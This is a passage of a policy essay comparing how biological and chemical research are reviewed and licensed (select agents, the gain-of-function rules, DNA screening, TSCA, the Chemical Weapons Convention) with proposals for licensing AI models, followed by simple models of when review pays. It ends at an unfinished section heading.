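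A few kinds of experiment, including some that would make a select agent resistant to a useful drug, need a second permission. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), citing a review by Smith and colleagues, reports that laboratories sent the CDC 113 requests for experiments that might fall into these categories between January 2014 and December 2021. Only 20 met the legal definition, and officials refused 8 of those because they could have made a human disease harder to control. Officials decided from written plans. Testing the altered organism first, as a drug regulator would want, would have meant creating it.

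The university's own biosafety committee also reviews much of this work. Since the 1970s, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has required such committees to oversee work with genetically modified organisms at the institutions it funds. In August 2026, it proposed extending the rules to all research with biohazards, including unmodified germs that cause human disease, while reducing paperwork for low-risk work. The draft rules in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would require an institution that accepts any NIH money to apply them to all its biohazard research, even projects funded by a company or charity. They would still not cover a company that receives no NIH money.

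### What the programme has achieved

Anderson-Samways and Acharya studied the Select Agent Program for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to find lessons for AI. They concluded that the program had probably made the United States safer. No national rules governed the pathogens it covers before it existed. The government suspended or revoked 10 registrations from 2003 through 2016, and about 300 organisations were registered in 2016. The three former CDC officials they interviewed all thought registration worked.

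This is modest evidence. Ten sanctions in 14 years show that inspectors act on violations, but nobody knows how many accidents or thefts the inspectors prevented, and people who once worked for a regulator may be biased in its favour. The eight refused experiments are more persuasive evidence, because at least some of them would probably have gone ahead without the programme.

The study's main criticism is that the programme relies on a list of known pathogens. Apart from a few restricted experiments, the programme doesn't cover organisms that scientists might make more dangerous, which many experts regard as the largest biological risk. Several official reviews suggested assessing each project's risk instead, but the government never did. One former official thought managers feared that they lacked the expertise to judge risks and would be blamed for mistakes. With a checklist, they could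 blame the laboratory for not following it.

Judging each project is also difficult. In 2010 a National Research Council committee concluded that it would be decades before regulators could predict reliably enough, from an organism's genetic sequence, how dangerous it would be. The committee also warned that anyone who could predict danger that well could use the same knowledge to design dangerous organisms. The forecast predates modern AI, so its timescale may be wrong, but the warning applies even more now.

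Canada combines the two approaches. Any laboratory that handles human pathogens needs a licence, and a research laboratory must first submit a plan for controlling its risks, including the risk that somebody could misuse its results. These rules cover newly engineered organisms. Stricter rules apply to a list of especially sensitive pathogens, but work on them makes up only 0.2% of what Canada regulates.

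For AI, Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend requiring licences both to develop and to release the riskiest models. They want well-trained government inspectors, with outside experts to advise them and check their work. They would combine fixed, secret tests with case-by-case judgement. They think slowing or pausing development may be necessary if nobody can assess a risk reliably.

They acknowledge that AI experts already favoured some of these ideas. The biological evidence illustrates those ideas more than it supports them. The comparison is also limited because an inspector can find out whether a freezer contains plague, but no test shows as clearly whether a model has a dangerous ability. Their advice about inspections has better support. A survey of about 2,250 violations found that unannounced visits to laboratories revealed more high-risk problems than scheduled ones, and two of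 the former officials said that laboratories tidied up when they knew a visit was coming.

### What the rules cost research

One laboratory official told Anderson-Samways and Acharya about a scientist who expected to wait a year for registration. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select-agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. A literature review by Stephen Morse (2015), which reports those surveys, found contradictory evidence on whether the rules had stifled research.

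In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002. Research grew overall and more scientists joined the field, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in American research funding as before. The rules probably don't explain the whole increase, because the government also spent much more on these diseases after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and laboratories may not have been able to use the new money efficiently.

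By 2016, laboratories had destroyed collections of microbes in 13 documented cases because it was unclear whether the samples counted as select agents (Kalra and Parker, 2022). Biologists disagree about where one microbial species ends and the next begins, so even a list of names can be ambiguous. A laboratory that isn't sure what it holds can avoid penalties by destroying the sample, but then it is permanently lost to research. An agency could prevent some of these losses by ruling quickly on doubtful samples and storing them safely in the meantime.

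### Experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is harmless, but a small part could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2014 the American government paused funding for some experiments on influenza and coronaviruses, and in 2017 it began reviewing such projects before funding them. A broader policy published in 2024 combined this review with older rules on research that people could misuse, and was due to take effect in May 2025.

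In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the federal policy for overseeing risky pathogen research and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The White House missed its early September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for experiments that could cause significant harm to society and that aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. The harm condition matters because the outcomes are very broad. One of them is changing which cells a virus can enter, which scientists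 do routinely when they design gene therapies.

An experiment that only *might* lead to one of these outcomes can receive money after a review. Suppose the plague researchers apply for a federal grant and think their experiment might make the bacterium better at resisting vaccines. The review would go as follows:

1. The lead scientist declares in writing that the project may be covered. Together with a university committee of at least five experts, she makes a first assessment of its risks and benefits.
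2. If the funding agency is interested, they prepare a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiment so that it can't produce a banned result.
3. A single national review body studies the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, or within 30 for emergencies and urgent national-security work.
4. The funding agency decides whether to pay.
5. The university committee checks the work at least once a year. If the experiment may have crossed into banned territory, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

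The weakest point is the first step, because the scientist decides whether her own project needs review and has an obvious reason to say no. The national body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative declarations each year, but it doesn't have to audit any. The penalties are severe and can include the loss of a university's current funding and a ban of up to five years on receiving federal life-science money. Agencies must also make compliance a condition of payment, so a university that lies could face a fraud claim.

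Scientists may face penalties for failing to recognise that an experiment has become dangerous. This gives them a reason to be careful, but experts can disagree about whether an experiment is likely to create a pandemic pathogen. An agency should punish concealment much more heavily than honest mistakes, or scientists may abandon useful work whenever they are unsure of the risk.

Opponents of the ban argue that it will leave the country less prepared for the next pandemic, as Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports. The evidence for this is unsettled. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that such research had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. Of the 11 publications GAO judged relevant, seven were commentaries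 and only two were research articles. This uncertainty is one argument for a fixed limit on risk. However, the benefits of basic research are often indirect and slow to appear, so looking only for vaccines that came directly from it would miss much of its value.

A regulator that suspends research before it has a review procedure delays harmless projects along with dangerous ones. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told scientists in July that projects flagged as potentially dangerous would remain paused until the agency set its own requirements. Many had already been on hold for about a year. The government gave itself until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance.

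### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order custom DNA from companies that build it from a digital sequence. A government can also intervene at these companies, because there are far fewer of them than laboratories. A company that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If something looks worrying, a specialist asks what the DNA is for, and the company can refuse the order. Harmless orders normally go through without an application.

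The US government has relied on research grants to encourage screening. A 2024 framework directed federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. It also covered the makers of tabletop DNA machines, so it would have applied to the engineer whose invention went to the patent office. Trump's May 2025 order called for a revised version, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) was still asking the White House to release it that October. The centre also wanted a federal programme to certify companies and clarify who is liable for biological harm, similar to Scherer's proposal for AI.

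Grant conditions can't bind buyers without grants, so universal screening would need a law. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in early 2026, would have the Commerce Department require DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft AI asked Congress for mandatory screening and record-keeping in June 2026, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. Their support is useful, though they give up little by recommending rules for another industry.

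In October 2024, Britain published voluntary screening guidance for companies. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory across the EU as part of a planned Biotech Act, which needs approval from the European Parliament and national governments. Common rules would be fairer to careful suppliers, who now bear costs that their competitors can avoid.

Screening has the same problem with lists as the Select Agent Program. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists won't be enough once novel organisms become easy to design, although it judged that this was well beyond the best AI systems at the time. A law should therefore let an agency update the screening standard quickly and test whether suppliers meet it.

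### Proposals for a separate body

The agencies that fund research set up the national review body under the July policy, and its members include government officials, although its name includes the word "independent". The body must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the agency that wants to fund a project makes the final decision.

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a Senate committee approved that year, would make the reviewer more independent by creating a Life Sciences Research Security Board outside the funding agencies. The president would appoint nine members to four-year terms, including five scientists and two national-security experts from outside government. The board would decide whether federal money could go to high-risk research. The bill covers named pathogens, such as the Ebola and Nipah viruses, and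 any other pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease. The board could add others by majority vote. This combination of a list and a general test resembles the Canadian system and is probably better than either alone.

The bill covers only federally funded work. GAO has repeatedly called for a single federal body to evaluate high-containment laboratories, including private ones that work on possible pandemic pathogens, but the government had not acted by December 2025. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes an independent authority for both biosafety and biosecurity. Epstein had warned in 2023 that private research could cause a pandemic.

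| System | Independence from funders | Privately funded work | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select Agent Program | Partial, since the CDC also funds or conducts pathogen research | Covered if it uses a listed agent | Can refuse or revoke registration, and refuse some experiments |
| Review body under the July 2026 policy | Weak, since funding agencies create it | Universities with federal money report it, and others are only encouraged to review it | Recommends, but the funder decides |
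| Risky Research Review Act | Strong, since the board would be a separate agency | Not covered | Could stop federal funding |
| Single evaluator urged by GAO | Depends on where Congress puts it | Would be evaluated | None as described |
| Canadian licensing | Licence doesn't depend on a grant | Covered | Can withhold the licence |

A board that controls only federal money can stop a university project but not an identical one in a company laboratory. The U.S. government acknowledges in the July policy that ending all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new law. Congress could extend the Select Agent Program's licensing requirement to experiments likely to create a dangerous pathogen, whatever organism they start with. This would use existing inspectors and penalties, and would add relatively few applications if the law defined those experiments narrowly. The CDC's programme would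 also need the specialists it has lacked for judging individual projects.

### AI tools for biological design

Biological design tools are AI models that propose new proteins or genetic sequences. Scientists use them to look for medicines and better enzymes, and can run some of the most advanced ones in a web browser. The results may not trigger any duty to report or obtain a licence, according to the *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*.

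The July policy requires a federally funded scientist who plans to make a dangerous organism designed on a computer to go through review, but it exempts purely computational research unless it involves a country or organisation on the government's list of concerns. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will monitor developments instead. Concentrating on the designs somebody intends to make is reasonable, since most are never made. But if the scientist works for a company with no federal money and uses no select agent, the federal rules may not require a review. And if a developer publishes a tool that can design dangerous organisms, a later review of one laboratory won't affect anyone else who has downloaded it.

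An agency could review only the few tools that might contribute to a pandemic, before their developers publish them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends a similar focus for government tests, because officials can't check a model for every ability that might cause a biological accident. A general computing threshold could miss some of these tools because they are small.

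Another question is whether general-purpose chatbots can help an untrained person do laboratory work. A randomised trial published in 2026 by Active Site, a research organisation, gave 153 novices a series of tasks modelled on making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

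The result offers some reassurance that chatbots had not turned most beginners into competent virologists by mid-2025. It is weak evidence about later models or people who already have training. Developers have since classified their models more cautiously. OpenAI, for example, gave the GPT-5.6 family a high biological and chemical rating. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, but had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

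These classifications are consistent with the trial, because a model may save an expert months of work and still be little use to a beginner who can't keep cells alive. But they rest partly on the companies' own judgement, whereas the trial measured what people managed to do. An agency would want both kinds of evidence, but it couldn't run such a trial for every release, since developers had already replaced the tested models by the time the results came out. It could run one every year or two, with experienced biologists as well as novices, and use the results to check whether the quicker tests were measuring the right things.

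## Reviewing chemical research and production

Unlike a virus, a poison can't multiply after release, so someone planning a large chemical attack has to make or obtain enough of it to reach every victim. Chemical controls therefore depend heavily on quantity, and most leave small-scale research alone.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and binds nearly every country, defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. The text published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack, and the type and amount of chemical must suit the purpose. The convention therefore lets a waterworks keep tonnes of chlorine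 but bans an army from putting any in a shell. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, also covers poisons not yet invented.

Inspectors can't observe intent, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also lists chemicals in three schedules and requires governments to report the sites that produce them, as well as sites that make large amounts of other organic chemicals.

| Group | Uses | Example | Yearly production that a site must declare |
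|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Few or none outside weapons | Sarin | More than 100 grams for research or medicine |
| Schedule 2 | Some commercial uses, usually on a modest scale | Thiodiglycol, found in some inks | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Large-scale industry | Phosgene, an ingredient of plastics | More than 30 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Ordinary industry | Acetone | More than 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

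Under *15 C.F.R. PART 710*, American companies send their declarations to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also licenses chip exports. BIS passes the details of declared sites to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects some of them. A member government can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none did so in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

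A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare them and isn't inspected by the OPCW. It needs its own government's approval to make more, up to 10 kilograms. The exemption spares medical researchers a lot of paperwork, but 100 grams of a strong nerve agent could kill many people. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* acknowledges that someone might make a weapon in a small laboratory or even at home. Inspections of declared factories would be unlikely to find such places.

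The schedules also change slowly. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent from a family that the schedules did not include. Governments added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical the next year, the first amendment since the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The general purpose criterion already covered the poison, so the attack was illegal, but a laboratory making small amounts of it would have had nothing to declare. A new agency would need both a broad ban, so that governments can punish the use of unlisted chemicals, and a list, so that inspectors know where to go.

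### Reviewing every new chemical

American law requires review of nearly every new industrial chemical, not just those on a list of dangers. Suppose a chemist invents a solvent for cleaning computer chips. While she studies it in the laboratory, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) doesn't require her company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). This research exemption covers small quantities, defined as no more than the work reasonably requires rather than by a fixed weight. It applies only if a qualified person supervises the work and the company warns anyone handling the solvent of the risks it knows about.

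The company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts producing the solvent commercially. If it plans to make 10,000 kilograms a year or less, it can instead apply for a low-volume exemption, which the EPA is supposed to decide in 30 days. The EPA can attach conditions to an exemption. A competitor that wants to make the same solvent has to file separately.

The company must submit the safety data it has, but the law sets no minimum list of tests. EPA scientists often estimate a new chemical's danger from data on similar ones, and they can order tests if they know too little. The review is therefore a form of licensing, short of full approval regulation. It starts with a written file, like a patent examination, but the EPA sometimes goes on to demand experiments, as in a drug review.

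Until June 2016, a company could usually start production if the EPA hadn't acted by the deadline. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* show that the agency dropped about 80% of submissions without a formal finding. Congress then required a finding on every notice, which increased this part of the workload about fivefold. The EPA completed 2,267 notices between then and 1 April 2025:

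| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |
| Blocked, at least until further testing | 23 | 1% |

A court later cancelled nine of the 23 blocking orders. The EPA's formal refusals are therefore very rare, though some companies probably withdrew because they expected a refusal. The review mostly changes how companies make and use a chemical, for example by requiring protective equipment or limiting what a factory may release into a river. The EPA refused exemptions more often, denying 358 of the 2,499 applications it finished reviewing, or 14%.

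### What the queue does to the review

On 28 May 2026 the EPA had 453 new chemicals under review, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a tracker from the American Chemistry Council, an industry lobby. Of these, 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. The council wants faster reviews, but its figures are consistent with an earlier GAO finding that the EPA met the deadline less than 10% of the time, cited in The New Lede's *Senate Republicans draft bill aimed to speed up new chemical reviews*. Companies cause some of the delay. In April 2025, 136 of the EPA's 427 pending notices were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order.

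The EPA's review queue is long even though few chemicals enter it. In fiscal 2024 it received 434 valid notices and exemption applications, fewer than the number of applications the patent office receives on an average day. In the six months to April 2025 the EPA received 84 notices and completed 72. At that pace, clearing the 427 pending notices would take about three years, even with no new filings. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law-firm briefing, counts 571 pending submissions of all kinds on 1 June 2026, slightly more than the 564 the EPA reported 14 months earlier.

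Companies filed 192 notices in fiscal 2024, down from 450 in fiscal 2017. The American Chemistry Council blames uncertainty about how long reviews will take. That may explain part of the decline, but the sharpest fall in the EPA's figures came in fiscal 2019, when the agency also raised its fees steeply. SOCMA (2026), another manufacturers' lobby, published a survey in August in which 70% of respondents said they had cancelled projects because of regulatory delays. Nearly half said the delays were slowing work on advanced chemicals, including replacements for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, some of which harm health. If that is right, slow reviews of new products can keep older, more harmful ones in use. An AI agency could cause the same problem by holding back a model with better safeguards while customers kept using its predecessor.

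The EPA's chemical-safety office has also lost staff. Michal Ilana Freedhoff, who ran it under President Biden, told senators in March 2026 that it had about 40 fewer people than when she left, according to Chemical Processing's *TSCA Reform Draft Sparks Senate Debate Over Chemical Safety, Innovation*. The National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that the agency has since moved some research scientists to help with the backlog. Its findings have not become more lenient. Beveridge & Diamond count only 13 notices in the first half of 2026 for which the EPA judged the product unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. For every other notice that completed the review, the EPA found that the product might pose such a risk, which leads to an order restricting it.

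Republicans in both houses of Congress drafted bills early in 2026 to speed up reviews. The Senate draft would let some chemicals skip review if they were equivalent to substances already on the EPA's inventory. Freedhoff objected that the agency had never reviewed most of those older substances. Clearing medical devices by similarity has the same weakness. Congress then postponed the changes and extended the EPA's power to collect review fees only until 11 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

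Despite these problems, TSCA is the closest working model for an agency that would screen everything new, and it remains manageable mainly because it exempts research. Chemists could in theory make more than 10⁶⁰ different drug-like molecules, according to an estimate quoted by Lawfare. If they had to report each new one they tried, regulators would receive too many reports to find the few that mattered. AI developers also produce many experimental models, so an agency would need a similar exemption for small ones.

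However, the EPA's review does little to stop chemicals from being used as weapons. It looks for harm to workers, consumers and the environment from ordinary use, and generally doesn't consider deliberate misuse. The EPA might allow a chemical that is safe inside a closed factory but useful to a poisoner, and require only that workers wear gloves.

### Controls on sites and ingredients

GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, describes a separate programme that the United States had from 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the places that held them. A site holding more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report it. The Department of Homeland Security designated about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, mostly based on the quantity and concentration of their chemicals. Each had to write a security plan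 that met 18 standards and admit inspectors about every two years. An ordinary research laboratory would seldom have held enough to qualify.

The programme also checked employees and unescorted visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist. By the end it was checking about 500,000 people continuously, at a cost of about $500,000 a year. Companies can't do this themselves because they have no access to the list.

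The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023. The House had voted for a two-year extension, but Senator Rand Paul objected that the programme duplicated the work of other agencies, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*. Congress had still not revived it when GAO reported. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, can no longer identify high-risk sites or order them to fix weaknesses. Its active chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal 2024 to 52 in fiscal 2025. GAO recommended offering companies a voluntary way to check their employees. CISA disagreed, although its officials told GAO that the lack of checks was a significant risk.

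Nobody has measured whether attacks became more likely after the programme ended, but its inspectors had found missing background checks and unmonitored intrusion alarms. Site owners have less reason to fix such problems when they know no inspector is coming. Private companies may still protect their own property well, but they would not bear most of the losses from an attack on a neighbouring town.

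Drug law controls certain chemicals used to make illegal drugs by tracking sales. A company that makes, imports or distributes these chemicals must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, which can refuse the registration. The company must also keep records, check who its customers are and report suspicious orders. A laboratory that buys one of these chemicals only for its own experiments usually doesn't have to register, so the supplier has to judge whether the laboratory is genuine.

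Traffickers adapt to lists of controlled chemicals. In 2017 governments agreed to control two of the main ingredients of fentanyl. Traffickers switched to close substitutes, which governments controlled in 2022. Such controls can still make production slower and more expensive, but an agency would have to update its list much more often than every five years.

### Software, synthesis or purchase

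Lists of poisons have a similar weakness, because software can now propose new poisons. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a program that a small company used to look for medicines. The program normally avoided toxic molecules, but the researchers had it look for them. In less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and many new substances, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The researchers did not make any of them, so nobody knows how many would be stable, practical to produce or as toxic as the program predicted.

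von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, replied that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents. This is a good objection to treating the 40,000 molecules as 40,000 new weapons, since an attacker who can't make a known poison won't be helped by a list of untested ones. A new molecule would mainly help someone who already had the skill to make it and wanted to avoid controls that depend on names.

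Reviewing this kind of software would be difficult and could do harm. A program that runs on an old home computer is far below any compute threshold. Drug companies also predict toxicity to avoid poisoning patients, and the EPA uses such predictions to judge many new chemicals, so restricting them could make ordinary products more dangerous. An agency should probably review only software that substantially helps with the difficult practical work of producing and handling a weapon. Tests of general-purpose models could also check for this kind of help.

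Reviewing synthesis would address the danger more directly, but nobody could approve every reaction in every laboratory. The most practical checkpoint is the contract laboratory, which makes molecules to order. Like a DNA supplier, it could check the customer and compare each order with known weapons. It could also flag unlisted molecules predicted to be highly toxic, though a specialist would have to sort out many false alarms, since some cancer drugs are also very poisonous.

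Someone with a private laboratory can avoid contract chemists but still has to buy ingredients and equipment. Checks on these purchases would work equally well against new and old poisons that need the same ingredients. They would work less well for ingredients that thousands of factories use, and a buyer could split an order among several suppliers. A shared record of the most worrying sales would make splitting orders harder. Purchases and contract synthesis therefore look like better places to start than software.

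### What a new agency would add

Senator Paul's complaint about duplication would apply to much of a new chemicals agency's work. The EPA already reviews new industrial chemicals, the Bureau of Industry and Security collects treaty declarations, and the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks drug ingredients. A second review of every new solvent would mostly add delay. It would be cheaper for the EPA to refer only the few notices that suggest a possible weapon, much as the patent office refers sensitive inventions to defence agencies.

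The new agency could do more good where no existing agency has the power to act. No federal law requires contract laboratories to screen orders for unlisted poisons, and since 2023 no programme has required high-risk sites in general to protect their chemicals from terrorists. The agency could take on both jobs, and could combine suppliers' reports to find buyers who split their orders among several companies. For site security, Congress could start with the old programme's standards and employee checks. It should make the authority permanent, because the old programme's inspections ended when one senator objected to renewing it.

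## How sure the reviewer must be

The EPA formally blocks only about one new chemical in a hundred. Most applications to an agency for dangerous technology would probably be acceptable too, so a reviewer who refused applications on slight suspicion would stop many good products for each bad one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the bad ones could do and how much the public loses while it waits.

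### Weighing harm against delay

Suppose a share *q* of the products submitted are dangerous. The review stops a dangerous product with probability *s* and wrongly refuses an acceptable one with probability *f*. Stopping a dangerous product avoids harm worth *H*, and a wrong refusal loses benefits worth *B*. A review takes *T* months and each month costs *c*, so every product bears a delay cost of *cT*. Review pays when

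*qsH* > (1 − *q*)*fB* + *cT*

The left side is the harm avoided per submission, and the right side is the cost of wrong refusals and waiting. Setting the two equal gives the break-even share of dangerous products:

*q*\* = (*fB* + *cT*) ÷ (*sH* + *fB*)

Take some invented figures for AI models. The review catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 5% of acceptable ones. A dangerous model would do $500 billion of harm, a wrong refusal loses $20 billion, and four months of delay cost $2 billion. The break-even share is then 3 ÷ 301, or about 1.0%. Changing one figure at a time gives:

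| Change | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Review catches 30% of dangerous models | 2.0% |
| Delay lasts three times as long | 2.3% |
| Review refuses 25% of acceptable models | 2.3% |
| Harm is $50 billion | 9.7% |
| Harm is $5 trillion | 0.1% |

With the original figures, delay does twice as much harm as wrong refusals, because every model has to wait but few are refused.

Even a worthwhile review would make many mistakes. If 1% of models are dangerous, 1,000 submissions would include 10 dangerous ones. The review would stop 6 of them, but it would also refuse about 50 of the 990 acceptable models, so only about 11% of its refusals would be correct.

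The refusals could still be justified. A refused model has an 11% chance of being dangerous, so refusing it avoids about $54 billion of expected harm and loses about $18 billion of expected benefits. In general, the reviewer should refuse a product when its chance of being dangerous, given the evidence, is greater than *B* ÷ (*H* + *B*), where *B* is the benefit if it is safe and *H* is the harm if it is dangerous. With these figures, the threshold is 3.8%. If the possible harm were only $20 billion, the same as the benefit, the reviewer should refuse the product only if it is more likely dangerous than not.

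### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows *q* for AI models. On average, each review loses about $2.7 billion if *q* is 0.1% and gains about $27 billion if it is 10%. An agency that can't tell which is right might still require review, because wrongly skipping it would cost ten times as much as wrongly requiring it.

This reasoning can also make an agency too slow. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator that doesn't know the odds and expects outsiders to judge its decision after the outcome is clear. The regulator tries to minimise its worst possible regret, and it limits or delays approval even when it isn't waiting for new information.

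The formula also isn't useful when the harm has no upper limit. As *H* grows, the break-even share approaches zero, so any review seems worthwhile however long it takes. For a possible pandemic or the loss of control over AI, an agency would have to compare the danger with others, including those a delayed product might have reduced.

Companies may also choose not to submit a product that they expect the agency to refuse. Suppose review deters 5 of the 10 dangerous models from applying, and the agency stops 3 of the other 5. It has then kept 8 dangerous models out of use, which avoids $4 trillion of harm for about $3 trillion in delay and wrong refusals. But dangerous models make up only 0.5% of submissions, half the break-even share, so the agency would look like a waste of money if it were judged by its refusals alone. That measure misses most of the benefit because it leaves out the 5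 models that were never submitted.

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) analyses this effect with a game between a company and a regulator. The company starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does. It can run up to two public experiments before applying for approval or giving up, and the regulator then accepts or refuses any application. Companies with the most promising products tend to apply earliest, while the others test more or withdraw. The regulator can deter the worst products but has trouble separating those just below its standard from those just above it, so an agency should expect many borderline cases. It may also deter acceptable products whose makers can't afford the process, and those losses don't appear in its records either.

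### Who pays for the evidence

A reviewer who doesn't pay for tests can easily ask for too many. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research to get a product approved. As results arrive, the company and the regulator update their estimate of the chance that the product is good. The company stops when the estimate reaches the regulator's approval standard or falls so low that more research isn't worth the cost.

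They compare several ways of dividing power between the regulator and the company. If the regulator can always wait for more evidence, it sets a high standard, and the company gives up on some good products too early. If the regulator commits to a standard in advance, it chooses a lower one to encourage the company to keep testing. Both sides do better with the commitment.

In a third arrangement, the company chooses when to apply and the regulator must decide on the evidence it has. When research is free and delay does no harm, the regulator approves too many bad products this way, and a standard fixed in advance is best. But when research is expensive or delay is harmful, letting the company choose when to apply can bring a greater total benefit to the company and the public, because a regulator that ignores the company's costs demands too much evidence.

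For AI, this supports agreeing on tests and passing scores before the results arrive. It gives weaker support for letting companies decide when they have tested enough, because all research results are public in the model, whereas an AI developer can hide a failed test. The agency could instead promise to accept a stated set of results if the developer has registered every test in advance.

### Slow adoption

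An agency doesn't have to choose between full approval and refusal, since it can let people start using a technology gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy deciding how quickly to switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology might prove disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it might be unable to switch back. If *μ* is the believed chance of an eventual disaster and *λ* is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one is coming, then for as long as nothing goes wrong

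d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

One calculation starts with a 20% chance of disaster and an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. The estimated chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Industries that could do the least harm should switch first, and the others should follow as confidence grows.

In the paper's numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. In the safest industries, the faster-improving technology is worth adopting sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18 according to the paper's equations. It takes longer to spread to every industry because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful, and because rapid future growth makes a short delay matter less compared with the total benefit.

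These periods depend heavily on the assumptions, so they are a poor guide to how long to delay AI. One assumption is that the two technologies start out equally good, so switching gains nothing at first. Others are that a disaster does damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and that half the industries using the technology can't go back. If the damage were smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement would speed up adoption. The most important assumption is that people learn about the danger simply by waiting, however few industries use the technology. If they can discover some dangers only through use, they learn less from a long delay.

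*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) covers learning from both use and waiting. It considers a company that knows at least as much as the regulator but cares too little about public harm or gains too much from success. The best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can expand in each period and changes as evidence arrives. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying, and its caution also helps the public.

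For Heron, the agency might allow 10,000 users in the first month and 100,000 in the second, then raise or freeze the limit according to reported incidents. This would work well for faults that appear in ordinary use. It would offer less protection if one of the first 10,000 users could cause a catastrophe, or if the company could do serious damage by using the model internally.

### What delay has cost

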